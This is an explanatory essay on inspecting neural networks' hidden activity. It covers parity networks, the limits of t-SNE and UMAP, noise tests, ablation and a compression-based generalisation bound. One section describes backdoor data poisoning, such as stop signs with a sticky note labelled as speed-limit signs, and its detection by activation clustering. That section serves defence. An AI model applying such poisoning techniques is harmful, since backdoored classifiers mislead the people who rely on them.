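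A network with hidden units can solve the parity problem. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, describes a network with 2^N hidden units in one layer for N bits, and a deeper one whose size grows only in proportion to N. Finding a solution by training is harder. *The subset parity learning problem* discusses a version in which only an unknown subset of the bits counts. Basic algebra recovers the subset from examples in a reasonable time, but the essay argues that learning algorithms cannot solve some problems that can be solved with algebra.

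### Two units and three widths

Two radial-basis units are enough to solve the two-bit parity problem. Each has the activation exp(−r²/s²), where r is the distance from the input to the unit's centre and s² sets the width. The centres are at the even inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network classifies an input as even if the two activations add up to more than a threshold halfway between the sums for even and odd inputs.

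Write q for exp(−1/s²), the activation at distance 1. The sums for the known inputs follow directly.

- An even input lies on one centre and at distance √2 from the other, so its activations are 1 and q², with the sum 1 + q².
- An odd input lies at distance 1 from both centres, so its activations are q and q, with the sum 2q.
- The gap between the classes is 1 + q² − 2q = (1 − q)².
- The threshold is half of 1 + q² + 2q, or (1 + q)²/2.

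The gap is above zero for every positive width, so the network classifies all four points correctly. The distance an input can move before its label changes requires a separate calculation.

In the medium and wide networks below, the smallest shift that causes an error from the odd input (0, 1) is towards (0.5, 0.5), which raises both activations equally. After a shift of length t, the squared distance to each centre is 1 − √2t + t². For s² = 1, the sum of the activations reaches the threshold of 0.936 when the squared distance falls to 0.760, at t = 0.20. For s² = 10, the threshold is 1.814 and the squared distance needs to fall only to 0.975, at t = 0.018.

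The shortest path from the even input (0, 0) to the threshold leads directly away from (1, 1), so both activations fall. At distance t, their sum is exp(−t²/s²) + exp(−(√2 + t)²/s²). For s² = 0.01, the second term is negligible and the threshold is 0.5, so t² = 0.01 × ln 2 and t = 0.083. Solving numerically for the other widths gives t = 0.34 and t = 0.019.

| | Narrow (s² = 0.01) | Medium (s² = 1) | Wide (s² = 10) |
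|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for even inputs | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.819 |
| Sum for odd inputs | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.810 |
| Gap | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| Smallest harmful shift, even input | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.019 |
| Smallest harmful shift, odd input | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Flip rate at σ = 0.1, even inputs | 71% | 0.1% | 45% |
| Flip rate at σ = 0.1, odd inputs | practically 0 | 2.4% | 40% |

For the kind of input that each network misclassifies more easily, the smallest shifts that cause an error are about 0.08, 0.20 and 0.02. The narrow network has the largest gap, but the medium one tolerates the largest shift. A width between those two, s² = 0.3, does better still, with a gap of 0.93 and a smallest harmful shift of 0.43. No classifier can raise that shift above 0.5, because neighbouring inputs with opposite labels are 1 apart.

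### What the plot finds and what the noise finds

Plots of the clean outputs would look the same for all three networks. An output unit can divide the sum by the gap and subtract a constant, so that every even input gives exactly 1 and every odd input exactly 0. This means multiplying the sum by 1 in the narrow network, 2.5 in the medium one and 110 in the wide one.

The hidden-layer plots differ between the networks. In the narrow network, the even inputs appear at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both odd inputs at (0, 0). In the medium network, the spots lie at (1, 0.14), (0.14, 1) and (0.37, 0.37). In the wide network, they lie at (1, 0.82), (0.82, 1) and (0.905, 0.905). These last three spots look like a straight line, because the odd spot in the middle is only 0.006 away from the line between the even spots. Someone who saw this plot would reasonably doubt the network, even if its outputs were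 good.

The same viewer would probably choose the narrow network, because its three spots are far apart. But at σ = 0.1 it misclassifies 71% of the noisy copies of even inputs. The rate can exceed 50% because the boundary is curved. The network outputs "even" only within a small circle around each even input, and most copies land outside it. The Jacobian doesn't reveal this problem, because a Gaussian is flat at its peak and nearly flat far from it, so the slopes at all four known inputs are almost zero. Very weak noise wouldn't reveal it either. At σ = 0.02 the narrow network misclassifies only about 0.02% of the even copies, while the wide network already misclassifies more than one copy in six.

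The noise test at σ = 0.1 detects both bad networks but does not distinguish them very well. Their flip rates, averaged over the four inputs, are about 35% and 43%. One network needs wider units and the other needs narrower ones. It is useful to combine the noise test with the hidden plot, which indicates which change each network needs.

Plotting the noisy copies in the hidden space combines the two methods. In the narrow network, copies of the even inputs move along the sides of the square towards (0, 0), where the odd inputs are. At σ = 0.1, about a third of these copies have both activations below 0.1.

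### Where hidden activity can go

The copies lie along the sides because hidden activity can reach almost nowhere else in the hypercube. Duch calls the parts it can reach with given network parameters "admissible spaces."

The triangle inequality determines the admissible space for the two Gaussian units. Their centres are √2 apart, so an input's distances to them must add up to at least √2 and differ by at most √2. In the narrow network, if one unit has an activation of 0.5, the other is below 10⁻⁷⁶. In the wide network, an input that fully activates one unit gives the other an activation of 0.82, so no input can produce (1, 0). None of the three networks can reach (1, 1), because no input lies on both centres.

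A wide gap between two clusters in a hidden plot is not necessarily a safety margin against input noise, since a tiny movement of the input is enough to cross it in the narrow network. The size of the gap matters more for errors that arise in the hidden activations themselves. The boundary lies 0.35 from the nearest spot in the narrow network's hidden plot and 0.003 from the nearest spot in the wide network's. Independent noise of σ = 0.01 on the activations would therefore flip about 37% of the wide network's labels and practically none of the narrow network's. Like the clean plot, this hidden-noise test makes the narrow network look more robust and does not reveal its sensitivity to small input changes.

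Adding noise to the activations can also create vectors outside the admissible space, that is, vectors that no input can produce. The output layer's errors on these vectors may matter little in practice.

### Clean clusters and a bad output

According to Duch's abstract, the plots lead to conclusions about the best architecture and training for radial-basis networks. His later papers develop one of these conclusions. Duch reported in 2007 that hidden layers had sorted the inputs into correct clusters even when the whole network was no better than guessing. He attributed this to the output unit, which can only divide the hidden space with a plane. Jung and Lee (2000), in *Analysis of decision boundaries of radial basis function neural networks*, likewise distinguish the hidden units, which map the input into a new space, from the output units, which draw linear boundaries there.

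*Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (Duch, 2018) illustrates the point with two-bit parity, replacing each input with a small cloud of noisy points. The network had two Gaussian units of equal width, and training placed one on a corner cloud and the other near the middle of the square. The plot of hidden-unit activity showed three clean clusters, with one class in the middle cluster and the other in the two outer ones. Nearest-neighbour classification in the hidden space labelled every new point correctly, but the network's linear output was right only half the time.

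The reason is clear when the centres are exactly (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), with s² = 1. All four inputs are equally far from (0.5, 0.5), so the second unit outputs 0.61 for each of them and can't help separate the classes. The first unit outputs 1 for (0, 0), 0.37 for both odd inputs and 0.14 for (1, 1). The classes therefore lie along a line in the order even, odd, even, and no single threshold separates them.

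But moving the second centre to (1, 1) produces the medium network, which classifies all four inputs correctly with the same number of units and a linear output. The failure therefore depends as much on the position of the centre as on the output unit. Even with the bad centres, a line separating one outer cluster from the rest would classify 75% of the points correctly if the clouds were equally large, so the 50% result also depends on how training fitted the output.

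The perfect nearest-neighbour score shows that the hidden layer has kept the classes apart, but not that it has learned parity. If the clouds do not overlap, the same rule applied to the raw inputs would also be right every time. Duch wrote that such a network "knows, but is not able to tell", a stronger claim than this experiment supports. Testing on bit strings absent from training would be more informative.

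### More than two intervals

*K-separability* (Duch, 2006) proposed an easier goal for the hidden layers. A two-class data set is k-separable if projecting it onto some line puts the points into k intervals, each containing only one class. Linear separability is the case k = 2. Two-bit parity is 3-separable, because adding the bits gives 0 for the even input 00, 1 for the odd inputs 01 and 10, and 2 for the even input 11. Parity with n bits is (n + 1)-separable by the same sum.

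Many other logical functions need more than two intervals. In a computer search, Duch found that fewer than 3% of the 65,536 possible functions of four bits were linearly separable, while about 22% needed three intervals, 45% needed four and 29% needed five. He conjectures that separation into intervals is easier to learn. Grochowski and Duch (2008) report in *A Comparison of Methods for Learning of Highly Non-Separable Problems* that a method based on this idea produced simple and accurate solutions in tests that included parity. These results concern specially constructed networks and do not show that ordinary training would benefit.

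Extra intervals also add boundaries that noise can push an input across. Suppose a network solves parity by adding the bits and rounding to the nearest whole number. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 on each bit gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.1 × √n, and the network makes an error when noise moves the sum by more than 0.5. For a string with both 0s and 1s, the error rate is about 1.2% with 4 bits and 21% with 16. Duch warns that small clusters are unreliable and that noise will erase them.

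### Reading several clusters per class

A linear output can separate two classes even when a class appears in several clusters. Four hidden units can solve four-bit parity if the first switches on when the input has at least one 1, the second when it has at least two, and so on. With this "thermometer code", the 16 inputs form five clusters at the corners 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. Adding the activations with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for these clusters, so one plane separates odd from even. This method needs N hidden units for N bits, far fewer than the textbook's 2^N.

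In a plot of only the unweighted sum of the activations, the clusters lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the classes alternating. A viewer might conclude that no plane separates the classes, although one does in the full four-dimensional space.

Training does not always produce such a tidy code. In an online reproduction of the four-bit experiment, cybertronai trained networks from ten random starts. Some failed to reach perfect accuracy within 30,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The successful ones varied widely in how steadily their hidden units responded to the number of 1s, with average scores from 0.45 to 0.90. In one network, one unit detected low counts almost perfectly, but another picked out particular strings at every count. A hidden-unit plot therefore describes one trained network and shows little about how another network with the same accuracy works.

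When a plot shows several clusters per class, one can fit a linear classifier to the complete activation vectors and test it on held-out inputs. If it classifies them correctly but the network's own output layer does not, the output layer needs more training. If it fails while a nearest-neighbour rule succeeds, the hidden layer has kept the classes apart, though no plane can separate them, as in Duch's noisy version of two-bit parity.

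## Hidden activity in deep image classifiers

The networks in Duch's plots had at most 30 hidden units. An image classifier with several hidden layers may have hundreds or thousands of units in each, too many to use as axes or to lay out as corners of a hypercube. The simplest alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the points linearly onto the two directions in which they vary most. If the centres of ten classes are all equally far apart, they spread equally in nine directions, so the plot can show only two ninths of that spread, or 22%. Classes that are far apart in the layer may then overlap in the plot.

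Non-linear methods avoid this by keeping neighbours together, though they distort most distances to do so. The most widely used are t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018).

### How t-SNE places points

The formulas in Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, amount to five steps.

1. For each activation vector, turn the distances to all the others into weights. A vector at distance r gets exp(−r²/2s²), divided by the sum of these values so that the weights add up to 1.
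2. Choose the width s separately for each vector, so that its weights are spread over a preset effective number of neighbours. This number is called the perplexity, and typical values are between 5 and 50.
3. For each pair, average the weights in the two directions and rescale them so that they add up to 1 over all pairs. Call the result P.
4. Place the points on the plane, give each pair there a similarity of 1/(1 + r²), and divide by the sum over all pairs. Call the result Q.
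5. Move the points little by little to reduce the sum of P × log(P/Q).

The sum in step 5 grows quickly if true neighbours lie far apart on the plane, but a pair with a tiny P adds almost nothing to it. Before the division in step 1, a vector three widths away has a weight of 0.011, and one six widths away has a weight of about 0.00000002. The layout therefore hardly shows whether two distant clusters are six widths apart or sixty.

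UMAP also concentrates on neighbours. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as linking each point to its nearest neighbours and then looking for a layout with similar links.

### Gaps, cluster sizes and outliers

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that people often use t-SNE and UMAP for tasks they are unsuited to. They considered both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, the density of clusters or how well classes are separated. Judging class separation is a common reason for plotting a classifier's hidden activity. Of the papers, 44% included no reason for the choice of method.

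Bergam and colleagues prove that strongly and barely separated data can produce the same t-SNE plot. This happens because adding a constant C to every squared distance in step 1 multiplies every exponential by exp(−C/2s²), which then cancels in the division. Suppose points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5%, but the possible t-SNE layouts are exactly the same.

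The silhouette score, calculated from the original distances, would show the change. For each point, the score is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance within the point's own cluster, all divided by the larger of the two averages. In the example, the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.015.

Outliers can also be hard to see in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw a point arbitrarily far from the rest, however extreme it is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 cases of fraud, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records. Jeon and colleagues, however, consider t-SNE suitable for finding outliers. The result of Bergam and colleagues is worrying for a noise test, because hidden activity unlike that of any known input might appear inside a normal cluster.

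A t-SNE plot can also hide ambiguity. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, moved an extra point along a straight line between the centres of two overlapping groups. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position on the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. When they plotted a trained network's features for CIFAR-10 photographs, t-SNE placed images the network was unsure about in well-separated clusters.

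### Checking a plot before using it

The plots are still useful, but conclusions about gaps need confirmation from the original activation vectors. One can calculate silhouette scores on those vectors, or count how many of each vector's nearest neighbours in the full layer share its label. If the classes separate much better on the plot than in the layer, the projection has probably exaggerated the separation. A PCA plot of the same data helps to spot outliers.

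Repeating t-SNE from different random starts shows which clusters appear in only some runs. However, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) warns that projections can be extremely stable while overfitting noise, so a cluster that appears in every run may still be an artefact. Running t-SNE on random numbers with the same dimensions as the activations gives some idea of what it produces when the data contain no real clusters.

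Trying several perplexities is also necessary, because low values tend to break data into small false clusters. Liu and colleagues developed two scores for individual points. Their perturbation score measures how far a point on the plot moves when its input changes moderately, and helps identify ambiguous points drawn in tidy clusters. Their singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes, and high values indicate false fragments. They recommend plotting the severity of fragmentation against perplexity and choosing a perplexity no lower than the bend where the curve levels off.

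Confirming a pattern with the plot that suggested it is also risky. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently use projections to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to false interpretations. A plot is usable if its pattern also appears in the original distances and persists across repeated runs and several settings. An explanation of the pattern needs a separate experiment.

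### Class separation before and after training

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, was an early detailed study of hidden activity in deep classifiers. They trained two kinds of network on each of three sets of small pictures: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the photographed house numbers of SVHN, and CIFAR-10. One was a plain network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The other was convolutional, meaning that its early layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and its last hidden layer had 512 units. The convolutional networks correctly classified 99.6% of the test images for MNIST, 93.8% for SVHN and 79.2% for CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5%, 77.4% and 52.9% for the plain networks.

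They ran t-SNE on the activations for 2,000 test images and coloured the points by class. They measured how well the classes separated using the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the plot that belong to its own class. A random arrangement of ten equally common classes would score about 10%.

| Data | What the plot shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
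| MNIST | raw pixels | 89% |
| MNIST | plain network, last hidden layer, before training | 84% |
| MNIST | plain network, last hidden layer, after training | 98% |
| SVHN | plain network, last hidden layer, before training | 21% |
| SVHN | plain network, first hidden layer, after training | 53% |
| SVHN | plain network, last hidden layer, after training | 67% |
| SVHN | convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 85% |
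| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 53% |

The untrained MNIST network is an important control. Its weights were random, yet its hidden plot had clear clusters because the pixels already separate the classes quite well. Clusters in a trained network are therefore evidence of learning only if they are better than those in both the raw data and the untrained network. The SVHN results show at least an improvement over the untrained network.

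Class separation on SVHN also improved from the first hidden layer to the last, and Rauber and colleagues saw this in most of their networks. On MNIST, the first layer already separated the classes well, and later layers mainly made the clusters more compact. This change in compactness is less certain, because t-SNE can alter how compact a cluster looks.

The neighbourhood hit counts neighbours on the plane, so it does not test whether the plot is faithful, and a projection that exaggerated the separation of the classes would score higher. It can also understate what the network can do. On CIFAR-10 the score was 53%, but the network classified 78.7% of the plotted images correctly. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that poor separation does not imply a difficult task, but claim that clear separation "surely implies" an easy one. The claim has some merit, because t-SNE never receives the labels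 and is unlikely to separate the classes by accident. But Liu and colleagues show that t-SNE can place doubtful cases in tidy clusters, so a clean plot may still hide difficult images.

The plots were more convincing as a guide to particular images. Many MNIST points surrounded by another class were misclassified, such as a 3 that looked like a 5. The convolutional network misclassified only two of 2,000 SVHN training images, and one of those was mislabelled in the data. Two images of a 7 lay next to the cluster of 1s even though the network classified them correctly. Rauber and colleagues suspected that the output layer had memorised these two and would fail on similar new images. One could test this by adding noise to these images and to ordinary 7s and comparing their flip rates.

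### Light digits, dark digits and the roles of units

In the SVHN plots, each digit class appeared as two clusters. Looking at the images showed that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark backgrounds.

To test this explanation, Rauber and colleagues blurred each image slightly, replaced it with a map of its edges, and retrained the networks. An edge map looks much the same whether the digit is light or dark. The double clusters disappeared, which supports the explanation. Accuracy also rose, by 3.96 percentage points (1,030 test images) for the plain network and 0.65 points (169 images) for the convolutional one. This is weaker support because the edge maps also removed colour and differences in lighting. The double clusters had done little harm to the convolutional network, which reached 93.8% accuracy with them. As in the parity networks,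 an output layer can often combine several clusters into one class.

Rauber and colleagues also drew maps in which each point is a hidden unit. Two units lie close together if their activations rise and fall together over the test images, or if one rises whenever the other falls. For a correlation r, the intended distance is 1 − |r|, so r = 0.9 and r = −0.9 both give 0.1. They coloured each unit by the class it best distinguishes from the rest. In the MNIST network, the units useful for recognising an 8 were scattered across the map before training and close together afterwards. In the SVHN network, nearly all units fell into groups by class. Unit 460 in that network responded mainly to 3s on a light background, which form one of the two clusters for that digit. It also responded to a 5 that resembled a 3.

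The colours show which units carry information about a class, but not which ones the network needs. The colours are also relative, so a brightly coloured unit may still be a poor detector.

### Removing units

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed units from networks, a procedure known as ablation, to test how much the networks needed them. Each network had three convolutional layers and two more hidden layers of 512 units. They trained one on MNIST, one on pictures of clothing and one on Kuzushiji-MNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. Removing a few units from a layer made little difference, so they mostly removed half of a layer. They repeated this with 100 random selections and measured the average loss of accuracy. They concluded that neither the strength of a unit's activity nor its preference for one class is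 enough to determine its importance.

They also compared UMAP plots of the intact and damaged networks. In the network for Japanese characters, removing units from the first layer reduced accuracy on one class by 30.9 percentage points and on another by only 0.4. According to the paper's introduction, removing units makes the classes overlap and so causes errors. In the detailed results, however, the neighbourhood hit barely changed in the hidden layers and fell only in the output layer, where the misclassified images no longer formed separate clusters.

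So a plot of hidden activity can look normal while the network's answers are wrong. One possible reason is that the damage moved a whole class in the same direction. Its members would still be each other's neighbours, so UMAP, rerun on the damaged activations, would draw much the same cluster. But the later layers still have their old weights, so the shifted class may now be on the wrong side of a decision boundary. By contrast, the class that lost only 0.4 points no longer formed a single cluster after the damage, but the network still recognised it.

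### When a second cluster is poison

Two clusters under one label may be harmless, as with the light and dark digits, or they may result from tampering. Someone who can add examples to the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the network misclassify any input that contains a chosen trigger. For instance, an attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note and label them as speed-limit signs. The network would still recognise ordinary stop signs, so its test score would not reveal the backdoor.

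Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a note the same label for different reasons, and that its last hidden layer should reflect this. They trained the network on the suspect data, recorded the last hidden layer's activation vector for every training example, and grouped the vectors by label. They then reduced the vectors to ten dimensions and split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving.

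On MNIST with 10% poisoned examples, Chen and colleagues' method correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples into poisoned and clean. Calling every example clean would score about 90%, so the F1 score is more informative. It combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. The F1 score was 99.96%, compared with 15.8% when they clustered the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews with a trigger word added. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the F1 score was still 99.7%.

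These scores measure how well the two clusters match the poisoned and clean examples. Someone with a real data set must first decide whether any of it is poisoned, because k-means returns two clusters either way. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide.

| | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9–29%, close to the share of poison | 30–47% |
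| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Examples given their own label after retraining without the cluster, divided by examples given the most common other label | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315 |

The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap, and for a class of warning signs the score was 0.09 with or without poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) later found many sets of only clean images that scored as high as sets containing backdoor examples. Cluster size is quick to check but could raise a false alarm if, for example, only 15% of the pictures of a digit had a dark background.

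The third test worked best. A network trained without the poisoned stop signs recognises them as stop signs, whereas it usually gives a harmless group the label it already had. This test can also fail, because a network that had never seen a light 3 might mistake it for a light 8, which would look like poison. The simplest further check is to look at an average picture or a page of thumbnails from each cluster, which would show the sticky notes in one case and the dark backgrounds in the other.

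Later attacks have made such checks less effective, because subtler triggers can leave activations from poisoned and clean inputs poorly separated, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

### One projection for clean and noisy inputs

The noise check needs the same axes for clean and noisy inputs, but each t-SNE run lays out the points afresh. Plots from two separate runs can look alike even when the network's response has changed a lot. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of D activations adds about 2Dσ² to the squared distance between any two noisy vectors, or about 10 with 512 units and σ = 0.1. Adding nearly the same amount to every squared distance has almost no effect on t-SNE, as explained above, so a separate run on the noisy vectors would hide much of the disturbance. Bergam and colleagues mention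 this filtering as a possible advantage of t-SNE, but the disturbance is what a noise test is meant to measure.

PCA avoids the problem because one can calculate its two directions from the clean activations and apply them unchanged to the noisy ones. Ordinary t-SNE has no formula for placing new points, since each point's position depends on all the inputs together. At least two workarounds exist, but neither is perfect.

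- Freeze the clean plot and place each noisy copy where it best matches its neighbours. Liu and colleagues use this construction for their analysis. But a small change in the activations can still make a point jump between clusters, so a jump on the plot does not prove that the network's response jumped.
- Run t-SNE once on the clean and noisy vectors together. With noise added directly to the activations, the original is then the nearest neighbour of nearly all its copies, because two copies differ by two lots of noise and a copy differs from the original by only one. Bergam and colleagues show that such a central point can be disruptive. Adding one at the mean of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions destroyed a plot of two clear clusters.

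Starting two runs from the same layout makes them easier to compare but does not give them the same projection. Meyes and colleagues did this, then shifted, rotated and rescaled each layer's plot to fit the previous layer's. This alignment helps when comparing layers, but in a noise test it could remove a real shift of all the points.

With any projection, it is worth reporting two distances in the full layer for comparison: how far each noisy copy's vector is from the clean input's vector, and how far the clean vector is from that of the nearest known input of another class.

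### Noise on an autoencoder's map

Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring the Black Box*, solved the problem with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Theirs compressed a classifier's hidden activity into two numbers, which served as coordinates on a map. Once trained, the autoencoder places any new input on the map by a fixed rule. They called the method self-introspection, although it involves training one network on the activations of another.

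Their MNIST classifier had 12 hidden layers of 200 units, so each point on the map stood for 2,400 activations. For CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional network but mapped only its last three hidden layers, 1,536 units in total. Test accuracy was 96.6% on MNIST and 76.2% on CIFAR-10. On both maps, each class formed a cluster and many misclassified images lay between clusters. The width of the gaps means little here too, because the autoencoder's training pushes all the points towards a single bell-shaped cloud.

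Pardo and colleagues made 200 noisy copies of a handwritten 1 at each of several noise levels up to σ = 0.3. As σ increased, the copies moved away from the original on the map, and many landed among the 2s and 4s. They then trained an identical classifier on images with noise levels varying between 0 and 1. With this classifier, the copies stayed much closer to the original and caused fewer serious errors. Distances on the two maps are not strictly comparable because the classifiers have different activations, but which cluster the copies land in is still meaningful. The experiment used only one handwritten 1, so it doesn't show whether others would also drift towards the 2s and 4s.

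They also made adversarial changes, which are calculated to cause an error, to six CIFAR-10 photographs, taking up to 100 small steps towards each wrong class. When an attack succeeded, the plotted activity moved from the correct cluster to the target cluster, often through the region between them. The attacks could make the classifier label a white car as a ship, a plane or a truck, but not as a bird, a deer, a dog or a horse.

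Pardo and colleagues trained another network to predict the size of the classifier's error from the two map coordinates. On MNIST, its predictions were on average 100 to 1,000 times higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. It worked less well on CIFAR-10, where some cat images lay well inside the dog cluster and some dog images well inside the cat cluster. The network predicted low error for these images because their positions looked normal for the wrong class.

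The map therefore helps to predict errors on inputs that land between clusters, but not on those that land inside a wrong one. Pardo and colleagues suggest detecting adversarial attacks by checking whether their paths cross regions of high predicted error, but a user normally receives only the finished image, which may already lie inside the target cluster. The autoencoder's reconstruction might help in such cases. If it differs from the actual activations much more than is usual for clean images in that cluster, the hidden activity is unusual despite its ordinary position on the map.

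## How noise grows or fades from layer to layer

Measuring distances between complete activation vectors at every layer shows how noise changes as it passes through a network, without the distortions of a projection. The experimenter first runs a known input through the network and records the activation vector at each layer. The experimenter then adds noise to the vector at one layer, runs the remaining layers and records the new vectors. The relative change at a later layer is the distance between the noisy and clean vectors, divided by the length of the clean one. The network damps the noise if the relative change falls from layer to layer and amplifies it if the relative change rises.

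### Noise in a 19-layer image classifier

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, using VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. They had trained it on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image and 92.45% of the validation images correctly. They added Gaussian noise with a length equal to 10% of the length of the chosen layer's clean input. If the activations there have a typical size of 1, this amounts to σ = 0.1 on each.

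Wherever the noise was added, the relative change fell rapidly in the layers above. The paper plots this as curves without percentages, so a reader can judge only roughly how much each layer damped the noise. Some layers were also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, so part of the stability may come from training with a kind of noise.

The relative change can fall even when the noise has not shrunk. Suppose a clean activation vector has length 1 and the noise has length 0.1, so the relative change is 10%. If a layer adds the same vector of length 9, pointing in the clean vector's direction, to every input's activations, the clean vector's length becomes 10 and the relative change falls to 1%, but the noise still has length 0.1. Comparing the noise's length with the distance to the nearest known input of another class, as recommended earlier, avoids this problem because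 adding the same vector to all activations leaves both unchanged.

### Why a layer can pass a signal and damp noise

Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of a mapping M at an input x as

ψ(M, x) = average of ‖M(x + η‖x‖) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖².

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and η is a vector of independent random numbers, usually standard Gaussian. The noise on each input value then has a standard deviation equal to the length of the whole vector. This noise is very strong, about ten times as long as x in 100 dimensions, but for a linear layer, making it weaker only rescales the result.

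If M is a matrix, the numerator is ‖x‖² times the average of ‖Mη‖². The cross terms vanish as in the small-noise rule, which is exact for a linear mapping, and leave the sum of the squared entries of M. The square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm, written ‖M‖. Therefore

ψ = ‖M‖²‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖².

The identity matrix in 100 dimensions returns its input unchanged and has 100 entries equal to 1, so ‖M‖² = 100 and ψ = 100. A rank-one matrix keeps only the part of its input that lies along one direction. If x lies along that direction, ‖Mx‖² = ‖M‖²‖x‖² and ψ = 1. The last column of the table shows the typical relative change when the noise has 10% of the input's length, as in the VGG-19 experiment.

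| Layer with 100 inputs | Noise sensitivity | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100 | 10% |
| Rank one, x along its direction | 1 | 1% |
| Rank one, x at 60° to its direction | 4 | 2% |
| Rank one, x at 87° to its direction | 365 | 19% |

The aligned matrix passes the whole signal but only a hundredth of the noise's squared length, because random noise spreads evenly over all 100 directions. If the signal is almost perpendicular to the matrix's direction, the same matrix amplifies the relative change. Whether a layer damps noise therefore depends on how its weights align with the signal. A layer with many random weights has no preferred direction, so its sensitivity is close to 100, the same as the identity's.

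A real layer can't be rank one, because all its outputs would depend on a single number. It has to preserve enough directions to distinguish the classes, and noise along those directions passes through with the signal. For the same reason, the sensitivities of successive layers don't simply multiply. After an aligned rank-one layer, the remaining noise points in the same direction as the signal, so a linear second layer can't reduce it further relative to the signal.

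### From cushions to a generalisation bound

The layer cushion μ is a related measure for a whole training set. Let A be a layer's weight matrix and z its input activations. The cushion is the largest number for which

μ‖A‖‖z‖ ≤ ‖Az‖

holds for every training example. For a single input, the largest such μ is 1/√ψ, which gives 0.1 for the identity matrix in the table and 1 for the aligned rank-one matrix. The least favourable training example determines the cushion of the layer.

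Arora and colleagues found that training greatly increased the cushions of VGG-19, especially from the eighth layer up. They also trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, once with the correct CIFAR-10 labels and once with randomly shuffled ones. Both versions reached 100% accuracy on their training labels, but the version with correct labels scored 77.22% on validation images, while the version with shuffled labels scored 9.86%, no better than guessing. The version with correct labels also had larger cushions. This fits the idea that stability accompanies real learning, though the comparison covers only one pair of networks and the contrast between them is extreme.

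The main purpose of the cushions was to prove a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error on new examples. The proof compresses each fully connected layer.

1. Before looking at the training data, draw k random matrices of the same shape as A, with every entry 1 or −1.
2. Multiply the entries of each random matrix by the corresponding entries of A and add up the products. This gives k numbers.
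3. Multiply each random matrix by its number and average the results. The average approximates A.

Anyone who has the random matrices can rebuild the approximation from just the k numbers. The approximation error behaves much like Gaussian noise, so if the later layers damp such noise, a small k will keep the network's outputs nearly unchanged. Convolutional layers need a more complicated version, because reusing one compressed filter across the image would make the errors in different places depend on each other.

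A network with few adjustable numbers has limited scope for memorising. If the compressed network has q of them, each with r possible values, and there are m training examples, then with high probability

error on new examples ≤ share of training examples with a margin of at most γ + a term of order √(q log r / m).

The margin is the original network's output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other class, and γ is the most that compression may change any output. The limit applies to the compressed network's error. Extending it to the original network would require showing that the two networks also behave alike on new inputs, which Arora and colleagues left for future work.

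Their estimates for VGG-19 ignore constants, logarithms and the effect of depth. Layer 12 would need only about 22,700 numbers instead of 2.36 million, or 1%. But layer 6 would need 3.46 million, nearly six times as many as it has. With 50,000 training images, that layer alone gives a bound of √(3,460,000/50,000), or about 8, on an error rate that can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore not useful for this network, although it is many orders of magnitude lower than the earlier bounds they calculated. They also acknowledge that in practice it is easy to measure how well a network generalises with held-out data. The link between damping and the alignment of weights with data is more useful for inspecting a network.

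### Sensitivity near and away from the training data

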